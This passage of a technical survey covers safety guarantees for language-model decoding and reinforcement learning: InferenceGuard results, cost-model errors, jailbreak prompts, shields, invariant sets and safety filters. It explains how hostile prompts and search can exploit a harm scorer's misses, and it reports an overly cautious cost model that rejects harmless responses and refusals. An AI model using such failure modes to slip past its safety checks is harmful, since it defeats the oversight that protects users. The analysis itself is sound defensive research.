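| Alpaca | No search | 6.15 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Best-of-500 | 7.78 | 65.74% | 145 |
| Alpaca | Beam search, 256 candidates | 8.69 | 61.79% | 82 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.14% | 65 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver | No search | 5.83 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
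| Beaver | Best-of-200 | 9.01 | 97.76% | 58 |
| Beaver | Beam search, 128 candidates | 10.31 | 97.36% | 39 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard | 10.26 | 99.7% | 39 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | 100% | 39 |

InferenceGuard is clearly better at staying within budget than the other searches, and neither model is less helpful on average with it than with no search. About one in eleven of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget. This does not contradict Theorem 2, whose guarantee holds only at the optimum.

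The best-of-500 result suggests that the search fails on prompts for which Alpaca very rarely produces a response within budget, probably less than once in several hundred attempts. Alpaca on its own stays within budget 29% of the time. If it had that chance on every prompt, 500 samples would practically always include a response within budget. For about a third of the prompts, they included none, assuming that the method picks such a response whenever it has one. The 29% average therefore combines prompts on which Alpaca is nearly always safe with prompts on which it almost never is. InferenceGuard's block-by-block search and its diversity term help with the second kind but do not solve every case.

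If Beaver's 100% result came from about 3,400 responses, the usual calculation for tests with no violations gives an upper limit of about 0.09% for the violation rate, at 95% confidence. The dataset's test split contains 3,400 samples, but that count may be rounded, or the tests may have used a different number, because no whole number of responses out of 3,400 gives the reported 91.04%.

That limit applies to the average over prompts like those in the dataset, whereas an almost-sure constraint applies to each prompt separately. One safe response is also weak evidence that the next response to the same prompt will be safe. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes the system exceed its budget every time. A test with 3,400 random prompts would miss all such prompts about 71% of the time. The responses were also short, and a text that is harmless after 128 tokens may become harmful later.

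The paper's average costs are hard to reconcile with these percentages. Alpaca without a search had an average safety cost of 1.33, although 70.5% of its responses exceeded a budget of 10. If both numbers described the same totals, the remaining responses would need an average cost below −19, so the two columns probably use different totals. Many of the averages are also negative, but according to the description of the algorithm, $z$ can only decrease, which requires safety costs that are never negative. With negative costs, harmless sentences late in a response could restore the budget that a harmful passage had used up.

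### A learned measure of harm

"Within budget" means that the cost model gave a low enough score. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to evaluate the results, so the percentages can't be used to detect the model's mistakes. A response with a low score also may not be useful. One baseline method, which used the cost model to help select each token, kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within budget, but its average helpfulness was 0.01. Its sample responses are ungrammatical fragments that don't answer the prompts.

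InferenceGuard's cost model came from Safe-RLHF, a project that trains language models with a limit on expected harm. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for making language models helpful. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared the Safe-RLHF cost model with their own, which they trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each of two language models, one from Safe-RLHF and one trained with their own method, CS-RLHF. Both cost models scored all the responses, and human experts then checked the ones marked safe.

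| Responses from | Cost model | Marked safe | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | Safe-RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Safe-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
| CS-RLHF | Safe-RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |

The older cost model is extremely cautious. It accepted only 86 safe responses from the Safe-RLHF language model, while the experts confirmed at least 714. It scored one plain refusal as unsafe, apparently because it contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

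Pandit and colleagues attribute part of this caution to the model's training. The data include pairwise comparisons of responses, and the model has to give the worse response in each pair a higher cost, even if both are harmless. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

Excessive caution matters for the theorem because it can leave a prompt with no response within budget, not even a refusal. Missed harm is the more dangerous error, and the new cost model is no improvement here because 6% to 9% of the responses each model accepted were unsafe. Since the new model accepts far more responses, it also accepted more unsafe ones.

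These error rates do not carry over directly to InferenceGuard, which adds up costs over a response and compares the total with a budget of 10. But as a rough illustration, if 6% of accepted responses were harmful, a perfect score on 3,400 prompts would include about 200 harmful responses.

A search can make such errors much more frequent. Suppose that, for some prompt, every response the language model is likely to write is harmful, and that the cost model misses the harm in 1% of them, independently. A single response then passes as safe 1% of the time. Among 128 candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

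$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%.$$

The search picks the response that passes. With 512 candidates the probability rises to 99.4%. A more thorough search is more likely to find a safe response where one exists, but also more likely to find an unsafe response that the cost model passes by mistake. Pandit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about choosing the best of $N$ responses. When the scores contain errors, their bound on the resulting error in the choice grows with $N$, so more candidates are not always better.

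### Hostile prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce what its safety training should prevent. PKU-SafeRLHF contains openly harmful requests, such as a question about attacking a bank's computers, but Ji and colleagues did not test prompts designed to defeat InferenceGuard. They leave jailbreaking to future work, including the analysis of whether their guarantees hold in that setting.

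The prompt is the starting state of the MDP, and the probability in Theorem 2 covers only the choice of tokens after it. Formally, the theorem applies to each prompt that has a response within budget, including a hostile one. The test results are less general because they are averages over the prompts of one dataset. A hostile user can search for a rare prompt on which the system fails and use it repeatedly.

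Such a hostile prompt can also make safe responses too unlikely for the search to find. A refusal within budget may still exist, which satisfies the condition of Theorem 2, but the search can only choose among candidates the language model generates. If the model writes a safe response once in 10,000 attempts, 128 independent samples include one only 1.3% of the time. The diversity term may help, but it comes with no bound on how many samples the search will need.

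The cost model can also fail, because its input includes the prompt as well as the response. An unusual prompt may cause it to give a harmful text a low score, just as a false sensor reading can make a robot's position appear safe. The response then satisfies the theorem's constraint but is still harmful. Adding a standard refusal as the final step would not help, because the low score would not trigger it.

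### Later methods

The training method of Pandit and colleagues returns to a constraint on average cost. The Safe-RLHF project uses a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. CS-RLHF keeps the weight $\lambda$ fixed and applies it only to the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda \max\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - d,\, 0\}.$$

Here $r$ is the helpfulness score of a response and $c$ is its harm score, between 0 and 1. Their theorem states that if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of $r$, the exact optimum has an average harm score of at most $d + \epsilon$ and is at least as helpful as the best policy that meets the limit $d$. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that the average helpfulness of that best policy is not negative. If it can be negative, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

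Pandit and colleagues state that the constraint holds in expectation and not for each response, although their title includes the word "certifiable". The expectation is over both prompts and responses, so safe answers to ordinary questions can offset harmful answers to others. With $d = 0.5$, the threshold below which their plots count a response as safe, a policy could have a harm score of 1 on half of its responses and still satisfy the constraint. The bound is also loose for realistic weights. If helpfulness lies between 0 and 10 and $\lambda$ is 30, the largest value they describe, the theorem permits an average harm score of 0.83.

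Another result comes closer to a guarantee for single responses. The system samples $N$ responses, subtracts $\lambda$ times any excess harm from each helpfulness score, and picks the highest. If at least one of the $N$ responses has a harm score of at most $d$, the same condition on $\lambda$ ensures that the chosen one has a harm score of at most $d + \epsilon$. In that case, discarding every response above $d$ would guarantee a score of at most $d$ with no condition on $\lambda$. Both methods need at least one safe candidate, and a hostile prompt can prevent the system from generating one.

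Pandit and colleagues tested their model on 120 jailbreak prompts that were not in the training data. It gave 14 unsafe responses, compared with 98 for the Safe-RLHF model. This is a large improvement, though the cost model that had guided their training also judged the responses. In a separate experiment with $\lambda = 30$, all responses to ordinary and hostile prompts received safe scores, but many became much less helpful. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not remain safe as jailbreak prompts evolve.

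*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) instead adjusts the model's input. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method changes these numbers slightly until the response receives a low harm score. OpenAI's moderation service rates the response from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories of harm, and the method uses the highest rating as the score.

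Let $X$ be the embeddings of the prompt and $\Phi(X)$ the harm score of the resulting response. The method cannot differentiate $\Phi$, so it adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, generates a response for each altered version, and estimates the direction in which the score rises:

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu}\, U_i,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. If noise in some direction raises the score, the next step moves the embeddings the opposite way. The method repeats this up to ten times and stops once the score falls below 0.1. A further rule keeps the embeddings close to the original ones, and each altered embedding remained closest to its original token, so the prompt still reads the same.

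The mathematics concerns the quality of the estimate $g$ but does not show that the final response will be safe. It assumes that small changes to $X$ cause only proportionally small changes in the score. Saglam and Kalogerias note that nobody can verify such conditions from the outside. The assumption is also doubtful for a model that either refuses or complies, because a tiny change in the input may switch its behavior.

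The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 400 direct harmful requests. Two steps were usually enough. They claim in their abstract that the method can neutralise every response that the moderation service flagged, but write in their introduction that it "nearly eliminates" them. On 210 harmless prompts with adversarial wording, the average harm score did not increase for any model, and the method preserved the substance of responses that were already safe.

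These tests cover many more hostile prompts than those of Pandit and colleagues, but they share the weakness of relying on a single measure. The moderation service provides both the score that the method minimises and the score used to judge success. If the service misses the harm in a response, the method does not correct for it and the response counts as a success. The same is true of any harm outside the 13 categories.

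## Disturbance sequences, shields and safety filters

A hostile prompt sets the starting state of a run. In a physical system, an opponent may also interfere at every later step, for example by pushing a robot or cutting in front of a car. Such outside influences on the state are called disturbances. Almost-sure guarantees assume that disturbances are random. Whether the guarantees still hold when an adversary picks the disturbances depends mainly on which disturbances the model treats as possible.

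### When probability one covers the worst case

In a finite MDP, a policy that stays safe with probability one also stays safe when an adversary chooses among the transitions that have positive probability. Any violation happens after a finite number of steps, so the probability of the steps leading to it is a product of finitely many positive numbers and is itself positive. For example, if ten transitions in a row, each with probability 0.001, lead to a collision, that sequence has probability $10^{-30}$. This is too small to observe in practice, but it is not zero, so the policy fails the almost-sure constraint.

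Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, use this fact to define safe actions in runs of $H$ steps. Let $\mathcal U_H$ be the set of unsafe states and $\Delta_h(s,a)$ the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Working backwards from the end, they define the potentially unsafe states:

$$\mathcal U_h = \mathcal U_{h+1} \cup \{\, s : \Delta_h(s,a) \cap \mathcal U_{h+1} \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } a \,\}.$$

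A state belongs to $\mathcal U_1$ if it is unsafe or if every action could lead to a state already in the set. A feasible policy exists exactly when the starting state lies outside $\mathcal U_1$. The set depends only on which transition probabilities are zero, as in the recursion for the minimal damage budget.

The argument needs a violation that happens at some definite step. An adversary who chose each coin toss could produce heads forever, an outcome with probability zero. Similarly, an adversary who controlled the random transitions might keep a long-run average above its limit forever, although random transitions would almost surely bring it down.

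Continuous states open another gap. Consider an object at position $x$ that moves according to

$$x' = x + u + w,$$

where $u$ is the action and $w$ the disturbance. The object must stay within $|x| \le 1$, and the controller can move it by at most 0.5 per step. Suppose that $w$ is uniformly distributed between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, and that the object starts at zero. The policy steers towards zero, except that a programming error makes it move 0.5 to the right when $x$ is exactly 0.3.

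A random disturbance lands the object on exactly 0.3 with probability zero, so the policy is safe with probability one. An adversary can choose $w = 0.3$ and then $w = 0.5$, both within the model's range, and take the object to $0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3$.

If the system and the policy are both continuous, a constraint that holds with probability one holds for every sequence of disturbances in the support. This is because small changes in the disturbances cause only small changes in the position, so if one sequence of pushes takes the object past the limit, all sufficiently similar sequences do too, and together they have positive probability. A policy that switches abruptly between rules needs a separate check.

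### Noise without a bound

Now let $w$ be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25, and let the controller move the object as far as it likes. Even then, as with Gaussian pushes on a robot, no policy is safe with probability one. The best the controller can do is cancel the current position with $u = -x$, which leaves $x' = w$. The object then breaks the limit when $w$ is more than four standard deviations from zero, which happens in about 0.0063% of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is

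$$1 - (1 - 0.0000633)^{10{,}000} \approx 47\%.$$

Every other policy does at least as badly, since aiming anywhere but the centre raises the chance of landing outside.

Truncating the Gaussian at $\pm 0.5$ would make the problem feasible. But the original noise falls outside that range in about 4.6% of steps, and a probability-one guarantee for the truncated model would not cover those steps.

The alternative is to keep the Gaussian and accept a chance constraint. Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, do this for systems of the form $x' = f(x) + G(x)u + w$. Their method aims far enough inside the limit to leave room for the noise. For the object above, to stay within the limit at the next step with probability at least $q$, it is enough that

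$$1 - |x+u| \;\ge\; 0.25\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1 - \frac{1-q}{2}\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $q = 0.99$ the controller must aim within 0.36 of zero. For $q = 0.9999$ it must aim within 0.03, and for $q = 0.99999$ no action qualifies. At $q = 1$ the right-hand side is infinite.

The remaining margin also limits exploration. With $q = 0.99$, the policy can add random exploration with a standard deviation of 0.30 if it aims at zero, but only 0.11 if it aims at 0.3. When there is no margin even without exploration, the method switches to a cautious "stay" action. If the object is already outside the safe region, a sequence of "back" actions returns it within a fixed number of steps with high probability.

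Okawa and colleagues prove that the state satisfies the constraints at each step with probability at least $\eta$, which the designer chooses in advance. They assume that the designer knows a linear approximation of the system, a bound on the approximation error, and the mean and covariance of the noise. They also assume that the action directly affects every constraint.

The guarantee applies to each step separately, so with $\eta = 0.99$ it allows one violation in every run of 100 steps. In simulations of a pendulum and a robot arm, the observed frequency of constraint satisfaction stayed at or above $\eta$ at every step. An earlier version that ignored disturbances fell below $\eta$.

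### Bounded disturbances and invariant sets

If $w$ cannot exceed 0.5 in either direction, the controller, again limited to moves of 0.5, can keep the object within the limits forever by steering towards zero. From any position within the limits, its move leaves the object at most 0.5 from zero, so no allowed push can take it beyond 1. The same argument applies at every later step. It uses no probabilities, so it holds even if an adversary sees each action before choosing the push.

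Control engineers call the interval from $-1$ to $1$ a robust invariant set in this case. From every state in such a set $S$, some action keeps the next state in $S$ for every allowed disturbance. A system that starts in $S$ and always takes such an action never leaves $S$.

To find the largest invariant set, one starts with all states within the limits, $S_0$, and repeatedly removes those that an adversary can force out:

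$$S_{k+1} = \{\, x \in S_k : \text{some } u \text{ gives } x' \in S_k \text{ for every allowed } w \,\}.$$

The set $S_k$ contains the states from which some policy can guarantee $k$ safe steps. With pushes of up to 0.5, the first round removes no states, so the calculation ends there. The calculation for pushes of up to 0.6 is as follows.

| Safe steps guaranteed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
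| Greatest starting distance from zero | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |

To guarantee one safe step, the controller must bring the object within 0.4 of zero before the push, which it can do if the object starts within 0.9 of zero. Each additional step lowers both limits by 0.1. For six steps the first limit would be negative, so no policy can guarantee six safe steps from any starting state.

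The same thing happens over several steps with the policy that steers towards zero. Suppose it was designed for pushes of up to 0.5, and an adversary applies $w = 0.6$ at every step from $x = 0$. The positions are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the object breaks the limit at step 6, even though the controller pushes back as hard as it can from the second step on. The proof does not cover these disturbances, which are only 20% larger than the model allows.

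The policy fails because the adversary keeps repeating a push slightly larger than the controller can counteract. A single push of 0.6 from zero would have done no harm, so a test that adds an occasional oversized push could easily miss this failure.

Keeping the system in an invariant set can greatly reduce reward, because the system must always leave room for the largest push. Suppose each step earns a reward equal to $x$, and the only disturbance is a push of 0.5 to the right that comes once in a thousand steps. Without the safety limit on single steps, a policy could hold the object near 1, with a violation about once in a thousand steps. A policy that allows for the worst case can never aim beyond 0.5, so it earns about half as much.

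The largest safe set is also hard to compute when a system has many variables. A drone's position, orientation and speeds make up twelve numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each has $10^{24}$ cells. For larger systems, engineers therefore look for a simpler set inside the largest one, such as a box or an ellipsoid, which rules out some safe actions.

### Shields

An invariant set determines which actions are safe, but not which safe action earns the most reward. A shield lets a learning algorithm choose the action and intervenes only when that action would take the state out of the set. For the object at $x = 0.8$, with pushes of up to 0.5, a shield would permit pushes to the left of between 0.3 and 0.5 and block all others, but at $x = 0$ it would permit every push.

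In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield automatically from a specification and an abstraction. The specification defines the forbidden behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. The abstraction describes what the environment might do. It can be much coarser than the real system and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the real system can do.

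Their main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

The construction turns this into a game. The environment chooses the next water level from those the abstraction allows, and then the controller chooses the valve setting. The controller loses if it breaks the specification. A standard algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the game in this region.

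For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres if nobody draws water, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank, and a rule that reacted only at 99 litres would act too late.

The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action after it chooses. The second method also works with a policy that is already trained. But a learner that never observes the results of its unsafe choices may keep making them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

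Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shielding is correct, meaning that as long as the abstraction is right, the shielded system never breaks the specification, during training or afterwards, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof uses the same step-by-step argument as the one for an invariant set.

The second is minimal interference, which means the shield blocks no more than it must. For any blocked action, they construct another MDP that agrees with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, and in which every transition the abstraction allows has positive probability. If the learner took the blocked action in this MDP, it would violate the specification with positive probability whatever it did next. A less restrictive shield would therefore be unsafe in some environment that the designer had not ruled out.

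Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If a new pump delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the tank. The shield also stops blocking actions after any observation that contradicts the abstraction. It only has to work in environments that match its model, so the construction counts such an observation as a win for the controller. In the tank example, all such cases lead to a single "paradise state" in which the controller has won for good and every action keeps the game in the winning region.

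In the moving-object example, this rule would switch the shield off after the first push of 0.6. Steering towards zero as before would at least delay the violation until step 6. A designer who expects unforeseen disturbances should therefore specify what happens after one occurs.

The abstraction also has to be precise enough. If it allowed an inflow of up to 50 litres per second, it would cover the new pump, but three seconds with the valve open could overfill even an empty tank. The controller could then never open the valve, and the game might have no winning strategy. The advantage over planning in the full system is that the computation needed to build a shield depends on the specification and the abstraction, not on system details irrelevant to safety.

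### Safety filters

A shield for a finite game can store its decisions in a table. For continuous systems, control engineers often use a safety filter, which calculates the correction at each step. The filter receives the learner's proposed action $u_L$ and applies the closest action that passes a safety test. If the learner proposes moving the object from 0.8 to 1.0, the closest safe action moves it 0.3 to the left instead.

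One common test uses a control barrier function $h$, which is nonnegative exactly on a set of safe states. For the object, take $h(x) = 1 - |x|$, the distance to the limit. The filter requires

$$h(x') \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x)$$

for every allowed disturbance, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ starts out nonnegative and the filter can always find an action that passes, $h$ never becomes negative. With $\alpha = 1$, the test is the same as for the invariant set. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the system brake earlier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the object at 0.8 must move at least 0.4 to the left.

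The survey by Wachi and colleagues relates barrier functions to almost-sure constraints at each step. This connection holds only if disturbances are bounded and the model is accurate. For example, according to Okawa and colleagues, a barrier method that Cheng and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2019 needs complete knowledge of how actions affect the system.

Finding a suitable $h$ can be as hard as finding a large invariant set. A predictive safety filter needs only a small invariant set, such as the states in which a drone hovers at a low speed. Before each action, the filter searches for a plan of $N$ steps that stays within the limits and ends in the small set for every allowed sequence of disturbances. It chooses such a plan whose first action is closest to $u_L$, applies that action and plans again.

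The guarantee follows by induction. After the first action, the rest of the old plan still leads to the small set, and the known policy for that set can supply the missing last step. So if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. If the computer fails to find a new plan in time, the system can follow the old one.

Suppose the pushes on the object never exceed 0.3, and the designer has verified only that positions within 0.3 of zero are safe forever. From $x = 1$, steering towards zero brings the object to at most 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and then 0.3 over four steps. A filter that plans four steps ahead can therefore use the whole interval from $-1$ to $1$.

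The plan has to include reactions to the disturbances. With four fixed moves, the pushes could add up to 1.2 by the end and carry the object past the limit, even though a controller that responds to each push is safe. Planning over reactions takes more computation than planning over fixed actions, so designers usually fix a simple correction rule in advance and tighten the limits by the error this rule may leave, which again excludes some safe actions.

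If the model comes from data, its error becomes part of the disturbance. Okawa and colleagues mention a predictive method by Koller and colleagues that keeps a system safe with high probability throughout learning. The method starts from a controller that already keeps the system in a known safe region.

### Stopping in an emergency

Shields and filters need a safe action in every state the system can reach. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement but assumes an emergency stop is always available. The stop ends the episode and returns the system to its starting state with certainty.

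Their algorithm, MASE, requires the safety cost $g(s,a)$ of each step, a number between 0 and 1, to stay below a threshold $b_h$ that may change from step to step. It does not know $g$, so it learns an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ with an error margin $\Gamma(s,a)$, and permits an action only if

$$\min\{1,\; \mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\} \le b_h.$$

If no action in a new state passes, MASE triggers the stop before acting. It also penalizes the previous action by $c/\min_a \Gamma$, so the policy learns to avoid such states. The penalty is smaller when the margins are wide, because the stop may then have been unnecessary.

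The safety theorem assumes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the margins are valid for all states and actions simultaneously. With that probability, no action that MASE executes exceeds its threshold, even during training. Wachi and colleagues set out to solve a problem with an almost-sure constraint, but their guarantee allows a failure probability of up to $\delta$ because an estimate from finite data can always be wrong.

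A second theorem gives conditions under which the best policy under the modified rewards is the same as in the original problem. It assumes that the optimal policy stays at least $\zeta$ below every threshold, that learning has reduced every margin to $\zeta/2$ or less, and that the constant $c$ is large enough for the penalty for a stop to outweigh everything the system could earn in an episode. Under the first two assumptions, the estimate is at most $\zeta/2$ above the true cost, and adding the margin raises it by at most another $\zeta/2$. The sum is still within the threshold, so MASE permits every action of the optimal policy. For 100 steps with rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the third assumption requires a penalty of about 173.

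The assumption about the stop is strong. A robot in a laboratory can usually stop and wait for someone to carry it back, though this takes that person's time, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a stop may be expensive in hazardous places, and they leave to future work methods by which the agent learns to return on its own.

The stop also comes too late if reaching a state is itself the harm. Suppose a push of 0.6 carries the object to 1.1, which is past the limit. No action there can pass the test, so MASE stops. It records no violation because it has executed no action above its threshold. The method suits harms that an action causes after the system has assessed it, but it needs a separate forecast for harms that a disturbance causes on the way to the next state.

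On two navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with a budget of 20 per episode, MASE stayed within budget in every episode, including during training. Sauté RL exceeded the budget in some episodes, and three methods without an almost-sure constraint did so repeatedly. MASE also learned faster than Sauté RL, but its final reward was lower than the other methods'. Wachi and colleagues suggest that frequent stops kept the system from exploring.

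This result is weaker evidence for the learned estimate than it seems. The threshold in these tests is the remaining budget, and no step uses more than one unit of it, so MASE permits every action as long as at least one unit remains. Stopping the episode once less than one unit remains would satisfy the limit with certainty, without an estimate or $\delta$. The estimate only lets the system continue after that point.

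The experiments also do not meet the assumptions of the theorem for this version of MASE. The theorem applies to Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a function together with its uncertainty, and assumes that the cost function is regular. For the usual Gaussian processes, this rules out jumps, but the cost in Safety Gym jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. The experiments also used a deep Gaussian process, a more complex model that the theorem does not cover.

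### Shields that allow some risk

A worst-case shield is useless for the object with Gaussian noise, because it would have to block every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses the transition probabilities to block only actions that are too risky. At $x = 0.5$, the probability of a violation at the next step is 2.3% if the learner does nothing and 0.0063% if it moves the object back to zero. A shield with a limit of 1% would therefore block doing nothing but permit the move to zero. It would let the learner aim up to 0.42 from zero, but the small risks would still add up over a long run.

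*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to systems without a known model. The method, inspired by a 2025 paper on probabilistic shielding by Hamel-de le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, adds a risk budget $x$ to the state. This budget resembles the safety state in Sauté RL, but it limits the expected cost from the current step onward.

A learned critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. When the policy proposes a distribution over actions, each action comes with a budget $y$ of at least this minimum. If the average of these budgets exceeds $x$, the shield mixes the proposal with the safest action until the average fits. Suppose $x = 2$, the proposal needs 5 on average, and the safest action needs 1. The shield then follows the proposal with probability 25% and takes the safest action with probability 75%, since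 $0.25 \times 5 + 0.75 \times 1 = 2$.

The difference from an almost-sure method is clearest in the update of the budget:

$$x' = Q_b(s') + \frac{y - Q_b(s,a)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $Q_b(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state. If bad luck takes the system to a dangerous state, $Q_b(s')$ rises and the budget rises with it. Luckier runs receive less, so the average stays the same. In Sauté RL, bad luck can only use up the budget. A run under ProSh may therefore end far above the original limit without breaking any rule of the method.

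The theorem limits the expected cost of every policy during training to

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta_b}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\Delta_b$ the largest error of the critic in any state. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a critic that is wrong by 0.1 somewhere adds 20 to the bound. The error can be large early in training, when the critic has seen little data. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues list settings in which it shrinks to zero, such as finite tables and very large networks under further assumptions. They also prove that the shield sacrifices no reward in the limit, but only for deterministic environments.

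In experiments, ProSh kept costs low during training. Only a version of Sauté RL was comparably safe, and it earned less reward. The comparison used average costs per episode, which is appropriate for ProSh but does not show how often individual runs exceeded the limit.

### Limiting total violation while learning

All of these methods rely on prior knowledge, whether an abstraction, a bound on the noise, a safe set or a reliable stop. Xiong and colleagues ask what a system can achieve without such knowledge. Some violation is then unavoidable, so they add up the amount by which each state's cost exceeds the threshold, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones, and limit the total.

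Their algorithm starts with an empty list of possible next states for each action, so every action looks safe at first. It adds each new transition that it observes, recomputes the potentially unsafe states with the backward recursion, and plans around them. With high probability, the total violation over $T$ steps grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{|S|\,T} + |S|^2|A|H^2,$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the price of discovering transitions. There are up to $|S|^2|A|H$ combinations of step, state, action and next state, and each can surprise the system once and spoil at most the $H$ steps of one episode. With 100 states, 4 actions and episodes of 10 steps, this term alone is 4 million, so the bound says nothing useful about the first 4 million steps.

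The first term comes from noise in the measured costs. The system needs many visits to tell a state just above the threshold from one just below it. No algorithm can avoid growth at the rate $\sqrt{|S|T}$ in every problem. But if all unsafe states exceed the threshold by at least a fixed gap, the total violation hardly grows once the system has learned which states to avoid.

These bounds assume fixed transition probabilities. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, let an adversary share control of the transitions:

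$$s' = f(s, a, \bar a) + \omega.$$

The system chooses $a$, the adversary chooses $\bar a$, and $\omega$ is random noise. For example, when a car merges into a busy lane, other drivers may speed up or block it in response to how it drives, which a fixed probability distribution cannot describe. The aim is to maximize reward against the worst adversary while keeping the expected total safety score at or above a limit $b$, also against the worst adversary.

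The adversary that most reduces reward may differ from the one that most threatens safety. If the object earns more reward further to the right, an adversary who wants to reduce its reward pushes left, while one who wants it to break the limit at $x = 1$ pushes right. An ordinary Lagrangian adds the two objectives, so a single adversary has to compromise between them and may end up harming neither. Ganguly and colleagues use a large penalty that applies only to a shortfall in safety. If a policy meets the limit against every adversary, the penalty is always zero and only the reward matters. Otherwise, some adversary can trigger the penalty.

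The algorithm does not know $f$, so it learns a model with error margins. In each episode it chooses a policy under the most favourable model that fits the data, and an opponent for it under the least favourable one. It then runs the two together and updates the model. The theorem limits the total shortfall over $T$ episodes,

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, b - J_u(\pi_t, \bar\pi_t) \,\big]_+,$$

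where $J_u(\pi_t,\bar\pi_t)$ is the expected safety score when policy $\pi_t$ meets opponent $\bar\pi_t$. Under suitable conditions, with high probability, $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

This is much weaker than excluding violations. A system that falls short by one unit in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a total shortfall of about $\sqrt{T}$ and never stops violating its limit. The score is also an expectation over the noise, so single runs can do worse than $J_u$. The algorithm picks the opponent $\bar\pi_t$ with its imperfect model, so a stronger adversary might cause a shortfall that $V_T$ does not include, although the same paper measures lost reward against the true worst case.

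The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, because small errors in the model can compound at every step. If errors double at each step, twenty steps multiply them by about a million. Even if every other constant were 1, it would then take around 20 trillion episodes for the bound to fall below the trivial one, in which every episode has the largest possible shortfall.

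In practice the algorithm does far better than that. Ganguly and colleagues tested it on two standard simulations, a pole on a moving cart and a pendulum, while an adversary disturbed the speeds and, for the pendulum, the angle. The average cost stayed below the limit for almost all of training on the cart and for all of it on the pendulum. As expected, a similar method with no safety constraint exceeded the limit in both. They did not compare the algorithm with another safe method. They name a bound of zero violation as a goal for future work.

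## False observations that make a safe policy unsafe

An adversary can make a system break a safety limit by altering only the policy's input, for example by adding a small error to a speed reading. In such an observation attack, the system still responds to actions as before, but the policy chooses its action for a state that the system is not in.

The object from the last section moves according to $x' = x + u + w$, where the move $u$ and the push $w$ are each at most 0.5 in size, and it must stay within $|x| \le 1$. Steering towards zero keeps it within the limit under any allowed push, provided the policy knows $x$. Suppose the object is at 0.5 and the sensor reads 0.6 too low. The policy receives $-0.1$ and steers upwards by 0.1, and a push of 0.5 then takes the object to 1.1. The push was within the modelled range, and the move was correct for the position the sensor reported. A shield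 with the same reading would have allowed the move.

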